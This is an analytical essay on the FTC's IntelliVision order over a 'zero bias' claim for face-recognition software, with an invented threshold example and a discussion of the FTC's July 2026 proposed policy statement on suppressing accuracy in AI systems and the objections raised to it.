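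Two weeks before the Rytr decision, the FTC rejected a petition from Scott Zuckerman, the chief executive of the spyware company SpyFone, to lift or modify a 2021 ban on selling monitoring products. The FTC found that Zuckerman had not shown a sufficient change in the facts or the law. To reopen IntelliVision's order, the FTC would likewise have to find such a change or decide that the public interest required reopening. It would also have to give IntelliVision notice and a chance to respond, unless the company consented.

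There is no sign that this has happened. The FTC's page for the case lists no modification, and *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology regulation, gives the order's status as "in force". The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026, but such statements do not amend existing orders. As of December 2026, the order appears to stand as the commissioners approved it.

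## What "bias" means in a claim of zero bias

IntelliVision claimed "zero gender or racial bias" without explaining what it meant by bias. The FTC called the claim false or unsubstantiated, also without defining the word. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and chairman since January 2025, wrote separately to explain why the case did not need a definition.

### Ferguson's reasoning

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the counts on accuracy, training data and spoofing "without reservation". He was concerned that readers might infer from Count II that the FTC considers software unbiased only if its false positive and false negative rates are the same for every race and sex, though he did not read the complaint that way himself. He wrote that unequal error rates were not necessarily the only or best definition of bias, and that the definition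 was open to "philosophical and political dispute".

He mentioned other questions one could ask, such as whether the developers intended to discriminate, or whether they took care to avoid creating artificial disparities during training. Another is whether a disparity reflects real differences in the world, or limits in the available information that would be impossible or too expensive to overcome.

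The same software can be biased under one definition and unbiased under another. If bias requires an intent to discriminate, software whose developer had no such intent is unbiased, however badly it performs for some groups. IntelliVision might have cited its "multi-ethnic" datasets as evidence of care, although training on about 100,000 people instead of millions would have weakened the point. Attributing unequal results to underlying differences between groups makes most sense for predictions such as whether a borrower will repay, because repayment rates may really differ. This explanation is harder to apply to errors in face verification, where two pictures either show the same person or do not, though physical limits such as poor lighting can still contribute to errors.

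Ferguson supported the count without choosing between the definitions. He argued that IntelliVision could have defined "bias" but had left customers to interpret it, so under the FTC's policy statements of the 1980s it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One reasonable interpretation of "zero gender or racial bias" was equal error rates for each race and sex, which IntelliVision's software did not have.

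He described the differences as substantial and along racial lines, which went further than the complaint. But even a small difference would count against a claim of zero bias.

Ferguson's focus on what the company said, rather than how its software treated people, has since become more important. On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral practice because it harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. The vote was 2-0, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC also concluded, in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, that Section 5 does not authorise discrimination claims of any kind.

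The FTC will no longer treat unequal error rates as unlawful discrimination, but it can still sue a company that falsely denies having them. The charge against IntelliVision was deception, so the new policy does not undermine it. The agency also agreed to modify some obligations from earlier settlements with car dealers, but Husch Blackwell does not list IntelliVision among the companies affected.

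### An invented example with two groups

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm panel has a threshold of 0.60 for everybody. It wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B, when the impostor and the resident belong to the same group. It also wrongly rejects 1% of residents in each group.

The effect of a higher threshold depends on how the scores are spread. This example assumes that they follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. Scores for images of different people average 0.228 in group A and 0.291 in group B, and scores for images of the same person average 0.833 in both groups. These assumptions give the following error rates.

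| Threshold | False matches, A | False matches, B | False non-matches, A | False non-matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for everybody | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.663 for everybody | 1 in 147,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.60 for A, 0.663 for B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4.5% |

If the developer raises the threshold for everybody, false non-matches rise to 4.5% in both groups. Group B's false match rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and group A's falls even further. Group B now has about 15 times as many false matches as group A, up from 10 times. But if the developer subtracts one rate from the other, the gap has shrunk by about 90%, from 0.09 to 0.009 percentage points. So the bias has either grown or nearly disappeared, depending on how one measures it. (With differently shaped score curves, the ratio might not grow.)

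If the developer raises the threshold for group B alone, the false match rates become equal, but the panel rejects genuine residents in group B 4.5 times as often as those in group A. No useful pair of thresholds makes both kinds of error equal here, because the software is worse at telling people in group B apart. Better training might solve that. The developer could also equalize the error rates by making the software worse for group A, which would help nobody.

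Separate thresholds create another difficulty because the panel has to use each resident's known or estimated group to apply a stricter rule to group B. Someone mainly worried about false matches might call this a correction of bias, but it would be bias to anyone who defines the term as deliberately treating people differently by race. In its August 2026 statement, the FTC criticised "racial balancing" by businesses that want to avoid unequal outcomes.

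### What a seller could prove

Taken literally as a claim about error rates, "zero gender or racial bias" would require equal false match and false non-match rates for every group. They would have to be equal at every threshold a customer might choose, and with every camera and kind of lighting. As with the spoofing claim, no test can prove that. If a tester makes *n* independent comparisons in each of two groups and finds the same false non-match rate *p* in both, the 95% range for the true difference is roughly

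±1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If *p* is 1% and each group has 1,000 comparisons, the true rates could plausibly differ by up to 0.9 percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons per group, that limit falls to 0.09 points.

Software that performed equally well for every group would probably still appear biased in enough comparisons. NIST's 50 demographic groups form 1,225 pairs. If a tester checked each pair at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 61 apparent differences on average.

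A seller can prove a narrower claim, such as that the false non-match rates for adult men and women differ by less than one percentage point at the default threshold in indoor lighting. If it tests 2,000 people of each sex, with one comparison per person, and finds a rate of 1% for both, the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.6 points, which supports the claim.

This claim specifies the groups, the error, the conditions and the margin, so a buyer can see that it does not cover false matches, race, children or use on a dark porch. A seller who printed "unbiased" in large letters above it would be making the same kind of broad claim that IntelliVision made.

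### Does defining the term solve the problem?

Ferguson's approach may seem unfair to honest sellers. The FTC does not define "unbiased," yet it expects sellers to have evidence for every meaning a reasonable buyer might have in mind. Some of those meanings conflict, as the separate thresholds show, so a company that uses the word without explaining it may be unable to support its claim, however good its software is.

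But sellers can easily avoid this by saying what they mean. A company can advertise equal false match rates if it has them, or a varied training set if that is all it has. Sellers also don't have to anticipate eccentric readings, because the FTC promised in its 1984 statement on substantiation to challenge ads only on reasonable ones.

The definition has to be easy to see. If a company advertised "zero racial bias" in a headline and explained in a footnote that it meant only that it had no intention to discriminate, most buyers would probably still expect equal performance. A clear definition establishes what the company has to prove, but buyers still have to decide whether it covers what they need. A homeowner may care most about intruders, while an apartment manager may worry more about residents who cannot get in.

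Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, regards IntelliVision as a conventional case. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he lists it with the actions against DoNotPay, Evolv Technologies and Workado. In his view, the usual deception rules apply unchanged when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about what its AI can do but lacks the evidence to support it. He was much less satisfied with the proposed policy statement itself.

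### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The vote was 2-0, with Ferguson as chair. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue a statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), he wanted the agency to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs", and cited Colorado's AI law as an example.

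PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's argument that a company may deceive consumers if it secretly trains its AI system to put another goal ahead of accuracy. The FTC reasons that companies have long presented their systems as aiming for the best and most accurate answer, and that consumers have come to trust these systems with medical and financial questions. It cites a figure that over 90% of users do not check the answers further. Its example is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

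Mistakes caused by technical limits do not count as suppression, although the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) points out that overstating a system's accuracy could still be deceptive. Companies may also pursue goals other than accuracy if they disclose them clearly, which would take more than a line in the terms of service.

The FTC applies the same reasoning to companies that alter outputs to comply with state law. It worries that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could lead developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid statistically uneven results. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its original law with a version that takes effect in January 2027, but the FTC says the new law "poses many of the same concerns". In its announcement, the FTC argued that such a law is "impliedly preempted", or overridden, to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

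It is unclear whether the FTC cited IntelliVision as a precedent in its statement. PPC Land mentions DoNotPay, Air AI and Rytr among the cases in the statement, but not IntelliVision. Sayyed cites two of the statement's footnotes when he lists IntelliVision and similar cases, but he doesn't specify which of them the FTC named.

The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026. A final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply Section 5 and would not create new duties.

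The concern behind the proposal is reasonable. Users cannot see what goals a developer trained a system to pursue, and a hidden political aim might matter to them as much as a hidden sponsor. Sayyed accepts that the problem is real and agrees with the FTC that a company's motive is no defence if it misleads consumers.

The proposal is also less restrictive than it may sound. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC would apply deception law to claims *about* AI models, not statements *by* them. A company could build a chatbot with a liberal slant as long as it did not claim or imply otherwise. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, still criticises how easily the FTC finds an implied claim.

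### Objections to the proposal

Sayyed objects that the FTC assumes companies made a promise when it should prove that they did. When an advertisement's meaning isn't clear from the ad itself, the agency normally needs outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, to show that people take the implied claim from it. The FTC instead combined slogans from several companies, such as "Meet your thinking partner", into one promise for the whole industry. Sayyed considers many of these slogans puffery. He also argues that the figure on fact-checking shows only that people rely on AI, not what they believe about its training. They may well expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

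Moriarty finds a similar problem in the FTC's *International Harvester* case of the 1980s, in which FTC staff argued that offering a product for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive, because doing so would have expanded the concept of deception "virtually without limits". Moriarty suggests that if AI marketing implies a promise of undistorted answers, it might equally imply that the company keeps users' data secure or obtained its training data lawfully. The FTC wanted to reduce the burden on AI companies, but it may have given future commissioners a way to increase that burden.

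Civil rights groups reject the assumption that reducing bias makes AI less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) argues that bias is itself a source of inaccurate outputs, and gives facial recognition as one example. It adds that the FTC did not cite any documented case of a consumer deceived by a company's efforts to comply with civil rights or state AI laws. The agency also did not explain how a company could tell when an objective becomes "unexpected".

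Either side can be right in the invented alarm panel example. If the developer trains the software on more people from group B and it gets better at telling them apart, both bias and total errors fall. If the developer raises the threshold for group B alone, the panel will reject more genuine residents from that group. A company that secretly raised the threshold while advertising excellent accuracy might well mislead those residents, whether or not it was trying to comply with a state law. The FTC could usefully ask whether a particular change made the product worse than advertised, which it cannot answer just by showing that the company wanted to reduce bias.

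The ACLU (2026) distinguishes speech from conduct. It argues that a developer's decisions about what a chatbot should say are usually editorial choices protected by the First Amendment, so the government may not use deception law to correct their political balance. But discrimination in screening job applicants or tenants is conduct, which states may forbid even when an AI system does the screening. Consumers may also reasonably expect AI systems to obey anti-discrimination laws. If so, compliance would not surprise them. The ACLU still supports ordinary deception cases about how well AI products perform.

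Sayyed shares some of the constitutional concerns and thinks the FTC applies its principle selectively. The FTC's examples of improper steering all involve left-wing aims, while it exempts refusals to produce unlawful content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Those refusals and limits also keep some users from getting what they want, so he would require disclosure of both kinds of steering or neither, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other.

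Sayyed and Moriarty also consider the argument against state laws weak. A company could follow Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which would satisfy the FTC's standard. If it can obey both laws, there seems to be little reason for federal law to override the state's.

### Express claims and implied promises

The case against IntelliVision avoided most of these difficulties because the company made an express claim. The FTC did not need a survey to show that "zero gender or racial bias" was a claim about bias, and it could presume that an express claim mattered to buyers. It could then use measured error rates to show that the claim was false under at least one reasonable meaning. If a chatbot company had advertised only a helpful assistant, the FTC would first have to establish that the advertising promised neutral answers, that reasonable consumers understood it that way and that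 it affected their decisions.

The FTC would also need its own idea of bias. In 2024 Ferguson could leave the word undefined because IntelliVision was responsible for the ambiguity in its own claim. But to decide whether a developer has distorted an answer, the FTC needs to know what the undistorted answer would have been. It can find this out for many factual questions, but a request for advice about a marriage may have several good answers. In a footnote quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), the agency concedes that the exact line between bias and its absence "may be difficult to draw", but adds that forcing a system to put a single ideological objective above all else would clearly cross it.

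An express promise can still be hard for the FTC to enforce. Szóka and colleagues recall that in 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate whether the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. They argue that the FTC would face the same problem in enforcing a chatbot company's promise of objectivity. That seems right for contested political questions, but it is no reason to doubt the IntelliVision case, because anyone can count how often a camera mistakes one woman for another without taking a political position.
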